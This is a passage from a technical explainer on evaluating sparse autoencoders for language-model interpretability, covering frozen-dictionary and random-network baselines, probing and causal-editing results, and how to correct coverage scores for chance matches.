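They used activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per dictionary, and from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072. They used 500 million tokens of web text for each dictionary. The trained and frozen versions shared the same starting values, data order and settings. The main comparisons cover JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. For the frozen weights, they tried isotropic and covariance-matched starting directions.

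The probing scores are held-out accuracies from *SAEBench*, so sampling luck affects them little. The next table shows BatchTopK results averaged over repeated runs, with 160 latents active per token. Frozen Decoder starts from covariance-matched directions and the other versions start from isotropic ones, as in the paper's main experiments.

| Activations | Dictionary | One-latent probing | Five-latent probing | Causal editing |
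|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Frozen Decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen Encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
| | Frozen Decoder | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
| | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen Encoder | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
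| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| | Frozen Decoder | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen Encoder | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

The frozen dictionaries do surprisingly well on one-latent probing. At Gemma's layer 12, a latent with a random encoder direction achieves 62% of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing (which would score 0.50), and at the other two sites it achieves 73% and 80%. Most of what looks like a learned match on these tasks therefore doesn't require learning any encoder directions.

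But the trained dictionaries still had higher average one-latent accuracy in all 30 comparisons, which covered five frozen variants (counting both kinds of starting direction), two architectures and three sites. The difference was significant in 21 of them under Welch tests, which compare two averages without assuming equal spread. The difference between Frozen Encoder (0.713) and trained BatchTopK (0.766) on Llama was not significant, because the trained score varied a lot between runs.

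Some one-latent gaps in the February 2026 version of the paper are larger than its stated range of 0.001 to 0.07 for all settings. Its averages for Frozen Encoder include gaps of 0.083 at layer 12 and 0.084 at layer 19. The smallest gap is between scores of 0.702 and 0.704, for a Frozen Decoder with the JumpReLU rule at layer 12. At layer 19, the same pair of methods scored 0.727 and 0.813.

With five latents, the trained dictionaries again had the higher average in all 30 comparisons. For Frozen Encoder, the gap grew at every site, to 0.118, 0.088 and 0.076. Using five latents instead of one improves the score somewhat even without learning, because nearly perpendicular random directions pick up different parts of a concept. In the round-cloud example with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, combining the best five would raise the AUROC from about 0.63 to 0.75. Korznikov and colleagues suggest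 that trained latents complement one another better than random ones do. They seem not to have tested the five-latent gaps for significance, since they mark none of them as significant, not even a gap between 0.882 and a failed run's 0.500.

### Interpretability and causal editing

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 latents at random from each dictionary, leaving out those that almost never fired. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of its top-activating passages. A second copy of the model then received 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and used the description to predict which ones did. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK dictionary and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen one.

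Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7. If random directions were enough to make latents interpretable, we would expect the opposite. Some of its latents had clear descriptions, such as the names of sports teams, but most did not. This is compatible with the earlier BERT result, because ten extreme sentences can share a pattern even if passages that activate the latent more weakly do not. The test by Korznikov and colleagues includes passages with varying activation strengths.

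Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, a researcher might transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. RAVEL, the benchmark that Korznikov and colleagues used, averages the rate at which the intended attribute changes and the rate at which the other attributes stay the same.

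An edit that does nothing fails on the first rate but does almost perfectly on the second, so it should score about 0.5. One Frozen Decoder dictionary for Llama confirms this. It collapsed in training, explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing. Its editing score was 0.485, within the range of the other fully frozen Llama dictionaries (0.482 to 0.498). The trained dictionaries scored 0.527 and 0.533.

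At two of the three sites, causal editing scored barely above that floor for every dictionary, so close scores there are weak evidence about whether learning matters. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative. The trained BatchTopK dictionary scored about 0.23 above the floor there, Frozen Encoder about 0.15, and Frozen Decoder only 0.07. Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the trained dictionary. Across all three sites, 20 of the 30 editing comparisons showed a significant difference.

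The paper's headline compares 0.69 (Frozen Decoder) with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 (Soft-Frozen Decoder) with 0.72 for editing. Neither baseline is close on both measures, since Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.659 on probing and Frozen Decoder scored 0.554 on editing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each metric is itself a small search, and it favours the baselines.

### What freezing leaves free

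A match score depends only on when a latent fires and how strongly. After training, both depend on the encoder and the threshold, not on the decoder. A baseline for random alignment must therefore freeze the encoder directions at random values, and only Frozen Encoder does this.

In Frozen Decoder, the encoder can learn any firing pattern that helps reconstruct activations from a fixed set of random vectors. If the activations contain a frequent cluster of French text, for example, the encoder may learn to turn on certain latents for French because the right combination of random vectors improves the reconstruction. Such a latent would be a learned detector attached to a random output. Frozen Decoder's strong probing scores therefore show that good detectors do not require learned decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues propose chance alignment in a large dictionary as the likely explanation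 for the probing results in general, but Frozen Decoder's scores don't show that its detectors are accidental.

Comparing the two kinds of starting direction supports this distinction. At layer 12, switching Frozen Decoder from isotropic to covariance-matched directions raised the variance that BatchTopK explained from 0.43 to 0.57, as expected when decoder directions point where activations vary. One-latent accuracy rose much less, from 0.669 to 0.692. For Frozen Encoder, covariance matching lowered one-latent accuracy in five of six cases, presumably because too many latents then read the same few dominant axes. A researcher who wants a strict baseline should try both kinds and use separate data to choose the better one.

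The Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline leaves even more room for learning, but each decoder direction can move only within a cap around its random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of these caps contains a given concept direction is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the baseline cannot align with arbitrary concepts beyond what its random start provides.

The bound applies only to perfect alignment. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start $\mathbf{w}$ can have the form

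$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{w} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$. A typical random start is nearly perpendicular to the concept already, so training can choose $\mathbf{v}$ to be almost exactly the concept direction. The decoder then has a cosine of about 0.6 with it. The latent whose start happens to be closest could reach 0.68. In 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above the average for a random direction, and every latent in the dictionary has this freedom.

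A decoder direction at that limit has moved by 63% of its own length, which is hard to call vanishingly small. Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE were still near that value after 10% of training, when the dictionary already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They interpret this as "lazy training", in which a network lowers its loss while staying close to its random start. But the observation is equally consistent with directions that have already learned a good deal. Soft-Frozen Decoder's success at editing is therefore stronger evidence that a decoder doesn't need to move past this limit than that it doesn't need to learn.

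| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still learn | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Encoder | The directions that decide when latents fire | Thresholds and decoder directions | A match required learned encoder directions |
| Frozen Decoder | The directions that latents add to the reconstruction | When each latent fires | A result required learned decoder directions |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Most of each decoder direction | When each latent fires, and a cosine of about 0.6 with any target | A result required large changes to the decoder |

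Even the Frozen Encoder baseline removes only what the SAE learned about directions. Its input still comes from a trained language model, which may have learned to represent the concept's positive and negative examples far apart. If so, a random latent scores better because of what the language model learned. Isolating that effect requires a language model with random weights.

A dictionary and its baseline may also differ in firing rates, which matters because latents that fire often can reach higher match scores by chance. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents, but other designs do not. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used dictionaries with random decoders as controls for the vision model DINOv2, among other settings. In every setting, the controls had more active latents than the trained dictionaries but reconstructed the activations less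 well. In three settings, the controls averaged 389, 929 and 1,177 active latents per token, while the densest trained dictionaries in the study had 552. Comparing match scores between such dictionaries would mix the effect of learning with the effect of density.

### How the conclusion changed

In the February version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude more narrowly that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and they offer the baselines as a protocol for future work.

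They also narrowed their claim about the artificial activations. The February abstract says that SAEs recovered 9% of the true directions, while the later one limits this finding to three of the four architectures. The fourth, plain TopK, recovered 43%, and nearly all of them in an easier version where every direction was equally frequent. The narrower wording fits the evidence better. If a baseline scores nearly as well as a trained dictionary, the test is poor at telling them apart, and the result leaves open what the dictionary learned.

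The later version of the paper adds a short protocol. Under it, researchers should train all three baselines alongside a new SAE, with the same data and settings, and evaluate them on every metric used as evidence of meaningful learning. They should repeat the comparison with several seeds if possible, and judge the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre GPU, so the baselines add roughly 36 hours per seed.

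The closest published follow-up, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), examines the benchmarks themselves using artificial activations with 16,384 known directions. It trains 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and adds three deliberately damaged dictionaries. Two have random weights, and one of these has thresholds tuned so that about 25 latents are active, as in the trained dictionary it imitates. The third keeps the learned encoder but shuffles the decoder directions among the latents. The paper also includes a perfect dictionary, which returns the true activations of the first 4,096 directions.

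Researchers can use these controls to test a metric, since a useful one should score the perfect dictionary much higher than the random ones. Shuffling the decoder directions isolates the decoder's contribution more cleanly than freezing them does, because the encoder has not adapted to the shuffled directions. Shuffling does not change any metric based only on when latents fire, including every match score.

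Random dictionaries are also a baseline for comparing two trained dictionaries. Researchers often match each decoder direction in one dictionary to the most similar one in another trained from a different seed. Even two random dictionaries with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions would have an average best cosine of about 0.09. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports such similarities against a random-dictionary null. In runs with limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between seeds remained within 1.5% of the null. Longer training made the decoder directions agree more, but agreement in what the latents did lagged behind. This supports the more modest conclusion of Korznikov and colleagues, since good reconstruction alone evidently does not mean a dictionary has settled on particular directions.

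### Random controls for interventions

A researcher who changes a latent and sees the output change needs to know how much any similar disturbance would change it. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), which introduces an SAE that learns a graph of relations between its latents, uses two controls for this. One adds or removes random directions of the same length as the chosen ones, and the other does the same with unrelated latents from the dictionary. Neither control changed the target output by more than 0.14 logits on average (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities).

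Matching the length is necessary but may not be enough, because Daniel found that isotropic directions have unusually weak effects. Unrelated latents make a harder comparison because they are learned directions and presumably point where real activations vary. The neutrino study also matched its control latents by how often they fire.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows how much such a control can change the conclusions. It studies a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings inferred from option prices, for a fund that tracks the US stock market. The data cover 45 trading sessions. The researchers could specify the concepts beforehand because financial theory identifies quantities that the network might use.

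The usual method, which looks for latents that correlate with a concept and reappear across seeds, found five families of concepts: moneyness (how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price), the market price, interest rates, and two measures of how volatility had recently varied between options, called skew and curvature. Linear probes on the latents also explained between 27% and 49% of the variance in four quantities unrelated to moneyness on held-out data.

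The researchers then patched the latents, replacing their activations and measuring how much the forecast changed. They compared each result with the effect of patching randomly chosen latents from the same dictionary. The moneyness latents had 4.49 times the effect of the random ones (p < 0.001). For each of the other four families, the average effect was no larger than that of the random latents.

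This control tests whether the chosen latents matter more to the forecast than others do. It does not test for random alignment, because the comparison latents went through the same training. The four families that failed may still correspond to something the dictionary learned, and the probes confirm that its latents carry much of that information. For those families, however, the control does not support the further claim that the network relies on the chosen latents for its forecasts. Guo and colleagues found the same gap between prediction and use in language models.

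The researchers also patched pairs of latents to look for interactions. The combination of moneyness and recent skew had a larger effect than most of 300 random pairs (p = 0.030). Five families form ten pairs, and this result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all ten. If the researchers chose this pair in advance, the result is moderate evidence that skew matters to the forecast in combination with moneyness, although patching skew alone had no more effect than patching a random latent.

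## Dictionaries trained on randomly initialized models

The frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues restrict the dictionary and leave the trained network alone. To find out what the network's training contributed, a researcher has to replace the network's weights with random ones, run the same texts through it, train an ordinary SAE of the same width on the resulting activations, and search again for the best match to the same labels. If a latent in the new dictionary identifies biographies of nurses as well as the original one did, the original match is no evidence that the language model learned anything about nurses.

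The comparison needs a new SAE trained on the random network's activations, because the old one was fitted to the trained network's activations. The new SAE should get the same number of training tokens, the same sparsity and as many hyperparameter trials as the old one. It also helps to count the latents that never fire in each SAE. If the new SAE has more of them, the search has fewer candidates and the baseline may be too low.

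The best-known precedent is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its decision. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomized. A map that hardly changes when the weights are randomized cannot explain what the classifier learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

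### What each kind of randomization keeps

"Random weights" can mean several things. Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with three randomized versions and a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the inputs with noise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) shuffled the entries within each trained weight matrix. The embeddings in the table are the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

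| Version | What it keeps | What an equally good match would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original initialization | The architecture and the starting scale of the weights | The match needs no training of the network |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The match needs nothing from training except the scale of the weights |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | The same, plus the trained embeddings | The layers after the embeddings added nothing to the match |
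| Shuffled entries | Every trained weight, in a random position | The match does not depend on how training arranged the weights |
| Noise inputs | All the trained weights, but no link between text and activations | Something is wrong with the scoring |

The difference between the first two rows matters because training changes the size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, the re-randomized models resembled the trained ones more closely than the initial models did, and they suspect that weight size is the reason. A researcher who uses only the original initialization may therefore mistake an effect of weight size for something the model learned.

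Keeping the trained embeddings makes the test stricter but narrower. The model learned any concept already present in those embeddings during training, but this version can only test whether the later layers added to it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further options. Reinitializing a single block of layers tests that block's contribution, and a partly trained checkpoint can help show when a concept appears during training. Another option is to rotate the activations at random. This is useful for single neurons, as in the *Network Dissection* experiment, but it is a poor null for SAEs because an SAE trained on rotated activations can learn the rotated directions.

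### Explanation scores for trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for every dimension of the activation vector, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They used 100 million tokens of web text to train each SAE. They trained SAEs on every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest.

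They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from its top-activating passages. They then tested each explanation by fuzzing, in which the same model receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the latent activates on those tokens. The explanation score is the AUROC of these judgements.

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In small models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Reconstruction measures were also much closer between trained and randomized models than between either and the noise control.

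The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the models, and when they varied the width and sparsity for another. They also tried very small dictionaries on the 1-billion-parameter model, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar explanation scores, so the score is insensitive to reconstruction quality as well as to whether the network was trained.

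Many of the randomized models' latents fired on a single word. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a re-randomized version, another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Such latents are easy to explain because the word alone predicts almost every firing. One latent from the trained model, by contrast, fired on both "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

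To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s total activation that falls on token $v$ in its top passages, the token entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\,\log_2 p_i(v)$$

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise. Entropy therefore distinguished the trained models from the randomized ones, which the explanation score had failed to do.

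Latents in the noise control had consistently high entropy and poor explanations, so high entropy alone is not a sign of an abstract concept. Entropy is more informative when combined with explanation quality. In randomized versions of the largest model, latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens tended to be harder to explain, while the trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens and were still easy to explain.

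Entropy can also make a latent look simpler than it is. In a dictionary for a small trained model, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Such a latent has low entropy, but its activation also depends on the surrounding text. Heap and colleagues present the measure as preliminary.

These results don't measure best matches to named concepts. The explanation score is an average over randomly chosen latents, and the explainer may pick any description that fits each one. A concept search starts with a fixed concept and keeps only the latent that matches it best. If 1,000 of the 262,144 latents in the largest dictionary were excellent detectors of abstract concepts, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about two times in three, and including one would hardly change the average. Two dictionaries can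 therefore have equal explanation scores but very different best matches.

### How random layers preserve the input

A random network still gives each token a fixed vector, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If its embeddings are random, the nearest other token vector to that of "nurse" should have a cosine similarity of only about 0.19 with it. A latent whose encoder direction is the "nurse" vector, and whose threshold is half its usual response to "nurse", would fire on that token alone.

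Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the original token vector remains part of the sum. Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs on this running sum, called the residual stream. Very wide dictionaries have room for a latent for every token. A dictionary for the largest Pythia model has 262,144 latents, about five times the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, while one for the smallest has 32,768, fewer than the number of tokens. This may partly explain why randomized small models had lower explanation scores.

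Heap and colleagues offer a more general account. Suppose that the input is already a sparse mixture of features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, $\mathbf{z}$ records how active each feature is, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

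The feature directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$, but $\mathbf{z}$ is unchanged. The output is still a sparse mixture of the same features, so an SAE may be able to recover them.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, for which no such identity holds. Heap and colleagues therefore built artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a small random network with one hidden layer. SAEs could describe the artificial data with much sparser activations than the noise before the network, but only slightly sparser ones after it. Random layers apparently make even noise look sparse, which supports a second possibility, that they create or amplify sparse structure as well as preserving it. Word vectors from GloVe, an older set of trained embeddings, also became easier to describe sparsely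 after passing through a random network.

Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure from their input or create it. For concept matches, preservation seems more important, because sparse structure that a network creates from noise has no connection to the text and so cannot help a latent predict a label. The artificial experiment measured only how sparse a good reconstruction could be after the random layers, not whether the latents corresponded to the original features.

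Random networks can carry some context too. At initialization, attention gives roughly equal weight to all earlier tokens, so the activation at each position includes an average of the text so far. That average is enough to distinguish English from computer code, or hospital vocabulary from legal vocabulary.

An inherited match can score high. Suppose the word "nurse" occurs in 80% of the nurse biographies and 2% of the others. A latent that fires on this word and nothing else, scored by whether it fires anywhere in the biography, has an AUROC of $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.80 - 0.02) = 0.89$. An SAE trained on a randomly initialized network could well contain that latent.

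### Named concepts in board games and proteins

A few studies have searched random networks for named concepts and found much larger differences than Heap and colleagues did. Karvonen and colleagues' chess and Othello models receive only a list of moves, so they have to infer where the pieces are. The reconstruction score below is the average F1 from using high-precision latents to predict the whole board in separate games.

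| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network's coverage in Othello may reflect no information about the board, even though it is more than half the trained network's. A given square holds a disc of a given colour in roughly a quarter of positions, so a detector that is always active would have an average F1 of about 0.4. In chess, the average would be at most 0.08, because no more than 32 of the 768 combinations of piece and square can be true at once. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the random networks' coverage in Othello (0.27) and in chess (0.11).

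The reconstruction scores are clearer, because they depend only on latents with a precision of at least 0.95. The random networks scored close to zero. The scores for trained networks are the best from more than 500 dictionaries per game, so an equally thorough search on random networks might raise the baseline a little, but it would be very unlikely to close a gap between 0.01 and 0.85.

Simon and Zou made a similar comparison on proteins. They studied a small six-layer, 320-dimensional version of ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as amino acid sequences. They trained dictionaries of 10,240 latents and compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. The concepts include binding sites, zinc fingers and other functional regions. A latent counted as a match if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on both a selection set and a held-out set of 25,000 proteins each.

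In the 2024 preprint, up to 2,548 latents per layer of the trained model matched Swiss-Prot concepts, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons per layer matched, covering at most 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid.

The shuffled model's lack of matches is reassuring partly because the scoring rule was lenient and could have created false ones. Simon and Zou counted a region as found if the latent fired anywhere in it. One latent fires on just two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 1.0 under this rule but 0.011 by the ordinary measure.

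The comparison was slightly uneven because Simon and Zou tried 20 dictionaries per layer for the trained model and six settings per layer for the shuffled one. A count of zero also means only that no latent passed 0.5, so there could still be weaker relationships. But neither point could plausibly explain a difference of thousands of latents.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran the control on a one-layer transformer language model by shuffling its weights. Many latents in the resulting dictionary fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), but the researchers could not make sense of which parts. The trained model's dictionary had latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). Bricken and colleagues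 concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

They reached that conclusion by looking at the latents, and someone who knows which model is random may try less hard to interpret its latents. But according to Heap and colleagues, automated explanation scores also differed between the two models in that study. This agrees with their own finding that the scores differ more in small models than in large ones.

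### Why the results differ

These results differ from those of Heap and colleagues largely because a single token carries more of a concept in English than in proteins or chess. English has thousands of words that each name a fairly specific thing, so a latent that detects "trainers" or "papers" gets a good explanation even in an untrained model. Proteins are written with only about 20 amino acids, so detecting one of them gives little information about whether it lies in a binding site. In chess, the last move alone does not determine where the other pieces are.

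Heap and colleagues suggest another reason, arguing that concepts in language are rare and that their rarity corresponds to meaning, while useful concepts in board games need not be rare. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average combination of piece and square occurs in at most about 4% of chess positions. These concepts are fairly sparse, but they don't appear explicitly in the input.

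The studies also trained their dictionaries on different parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues used neurons inside the model's only layer, after attention and a nonlinear step had mixed the token vectors. Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which preserves those vectors more directly.

A random-model baseline from one domain is therefore a poor guide to the baseline in another, and even within one language model it will vary from concept to concept. It should be high for "mentions a nurse" and low for "the narrator is being sarcastic". Researchers can estimate it roughly without training an SAE by scoring the presence of each vocabulary token against the labels on a selection set, then scoring the best token on held-out examples. If a single token reaches 0.89, a latent's score of 0.90 can be explained without a learned concept. This method misses information spread over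 several words, which a random network may also preserve.

### Probes on 100 random networks

Training linear probes on many random networks takes much less compute than training SAEs on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 random versions of the same models. It calculates p-values with the formula used for shuffled labels, but with random networks in place of the shuffles.

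The sentiment probes used the average token vector from each layer of BERT on 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. This makes sense because words such as "awful" and "wonderful" have their own vectors even in a random network, and these vectors influence the average.

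BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. With ten-fold cross-validation, each probe fitted 768 weights to only 900 sentences, so a modest advantage for the trained model would be hard to detect. Its advantage over random networks grew in later layers but never reached statistical significance.

For parts of speech, the probes classified individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only there did it remain significantly higher than in the random networks. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can usually classify them from the token alone. Only words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, require context.

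The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M on their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random average.

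That number measures how reliable the difference is, not how large it is. The explained share of variance can't exceed 100%, so the standard deviation among the random networks must have been at most about 2.5 percentage points. When random networks vary this little, even a small improvement is many standard deviations, and a few random networks would have been enough to reveal the difference. A few may not be enough for dictionaries, because training each SAE adds variation.

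The place-name result also shows how much the choice of null matters. Most of the predictable variance was already in the embeddings, so a test of what the layers learned should keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers, rather than compare against random guessing. A test of whether Pythia as a whole learned geography should randomize the embeddings too, because they were also learned in training.

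### When the random network has the concept too

Researchers disagree about what it means when an SAE finds sensible latents in a random network. The more pessimistic view is that a method cannot be trusted on a trained network if it also produces plausible results for one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such results as false discoveries like those in the salmon study. The comparison is apt if the claim is that the network computes the concept.

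But the activations of a random network contain a good deal of information about the text, whereas the dead salmon's brain had none about the photographs. The latent for "trainers" does detect that word. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may accurately describe the simple computation a random network performs. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and in the current title they attribute the problem to the metrics.

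*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* interprets its own part-of-speech result similarly. A layer that does not beat the random networks may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, much of which was already available from the token embeddings. The quantity of interest is how much the trained model adds to what the embeddings provide.

The random-model baseline tests whether training the language model improved the match between a latent and a concept. It cannot show that the latent fails to detect the concept, because a latent that relies on the word "nurse" may still detect nurse biographies well.

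A tie with the random network doesn't prove that the trained model failed to learn the concept. If one word already identifies 90% of the positives, a model that has learned the concept has little room to do better. A harder test uses examples without that word, such as biographies that describe a nurse's work but never say "nurse". A latent that detects only the word would fall to an AUROC of about 0.5 on these, while one that represents the profession more generally should still do well. Other words, such as "ward" and "patients", may still identify the profession, so the random network should also be tested on the new examples.

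Another way to address this problem is to use evidence from the model's outputs. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE trained only on activations is trained without information about how later parts of the network use them. If increasing the activation of a latent for base64 makes the model produce more base64, correlations in the input text cannot explain the effect by themselves, so the model must have learned to use that direction.

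Running the random-network and frozen-dictionary baselines together can show where a match came from. Suppose a latent for sarcasm has a held-out AUROC of 0.85. If the best latent with a frozen encoder on the trained network reaches 0.84, and an ordinary SAE on a random network reaches only 0.60, the language model probably learned to separate sarcastic text so well that almost any large set of directions would contain a detector. The match then supports a claim about the model but not about the dictionary. If instead the frozen encoder reaches only 0.60 and the SAE on the random network reaches 0.84, the SAE learned to pick out something that was already in the input.

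## Removing chance matches from a coverage score

Researchers who compare dictionaries usually test a list of concepts and report coverage, often as the share of concepts whose best match clears a fixed threshold. Some of those matches are due to chance, and their number depends on the width of the dictionary and the number of labels for each concept. Two dictionaries can therefore have different coverage even if they learned the same concepts.

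### One threshold for many concepts

Suppose a concept counts as covered when its best-matching latent has an AUROC of at least 0.75 on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. Suppose also that the dictionary has learned none of the concepts, and that its latents are independent and give every example a different score. Fewer than one concept in a hundred would pass by chance with 1,000 latents, but nearly all would pass with a million. If there were 100 examples of each kind, fewer than one in a thousand would pass with a million latents. Sparse latents have lower chance scores, but a threshold that excludes chance matches in one sparse dictionary can still fail to exclude them in a wider one.

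Most lists also mix concepts with very different numbers of positive labels. In a collection of 5,000 documents, "mentions a country" might have 2,000 positives and "mentions Liechtenstein" only 20. The table shows what happens to rare concepts when a researcher searches a million unrelated latents of the same kind.

| Positives among 5,000 documents | Expected best AUROC by chance | Threshold that 5% of chance searches pass | How often a latent with a true AUROC of 0.80 passes it |
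|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | About a third of the time |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.77 | About three quarters of the time |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | Nearly always |

With a fixed threshold of 0.75, the dictionary would get credit by chance for nearly every concept with 20 positives and almost none with 50. Raising the threshold to 0.82 for every concept would remove most of the false credits, but it would also reject a latent that detects "mentions a country" with an AUROC of 0.80, even though the best chance match for that concept would score only about 0.54. Each concept therefore needs its own null distribution, the range of best scores that the same search produces for that concept when no latent detects it.

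Rare concepts have the highest chance scores and the least statistical power because, with few positives, every latent's score varies a lot from sample to sample. Some unrelated latents then score above the real one. Held-out examples prevent this false credit but do not restore the power. If the researcher puts ten of the 20 positives in the selection set, the best chance latent there should reach an AUROC of about 0.89, so a latent with a true AUROC of 0.80 will usually score below it.

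Common concepts can also produce chance matches under F1, because a latent that is always active passes an F1 threshold of 0.5 for any concept present in more than a third of the examples. A separate null distribution for each concept also corrects for this, provided that the null dictionaries have some latents that fire as often as the trained dictionary's most frequent ones.

Shuffling a concept's labels estimates the scores that sampling luck alone would produce. To support the claim that the dictionary learned the concept, the researcher can repeat the search in several dictionaries of the same width with random encoder directions. With 19 of these, a simple rule is to accept a concept only if the trained dictionary outscores them all. A twentieth random dictionary would do so 5% of the time, so about 50 of 1,000 unlearned concepts would still pass. Controlling the false discovery rate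 across all the concepts would be stricter, but it requires smaller p-values, and therefore many more random dictionaries.

### Estimating how many concepts the dictionary learned

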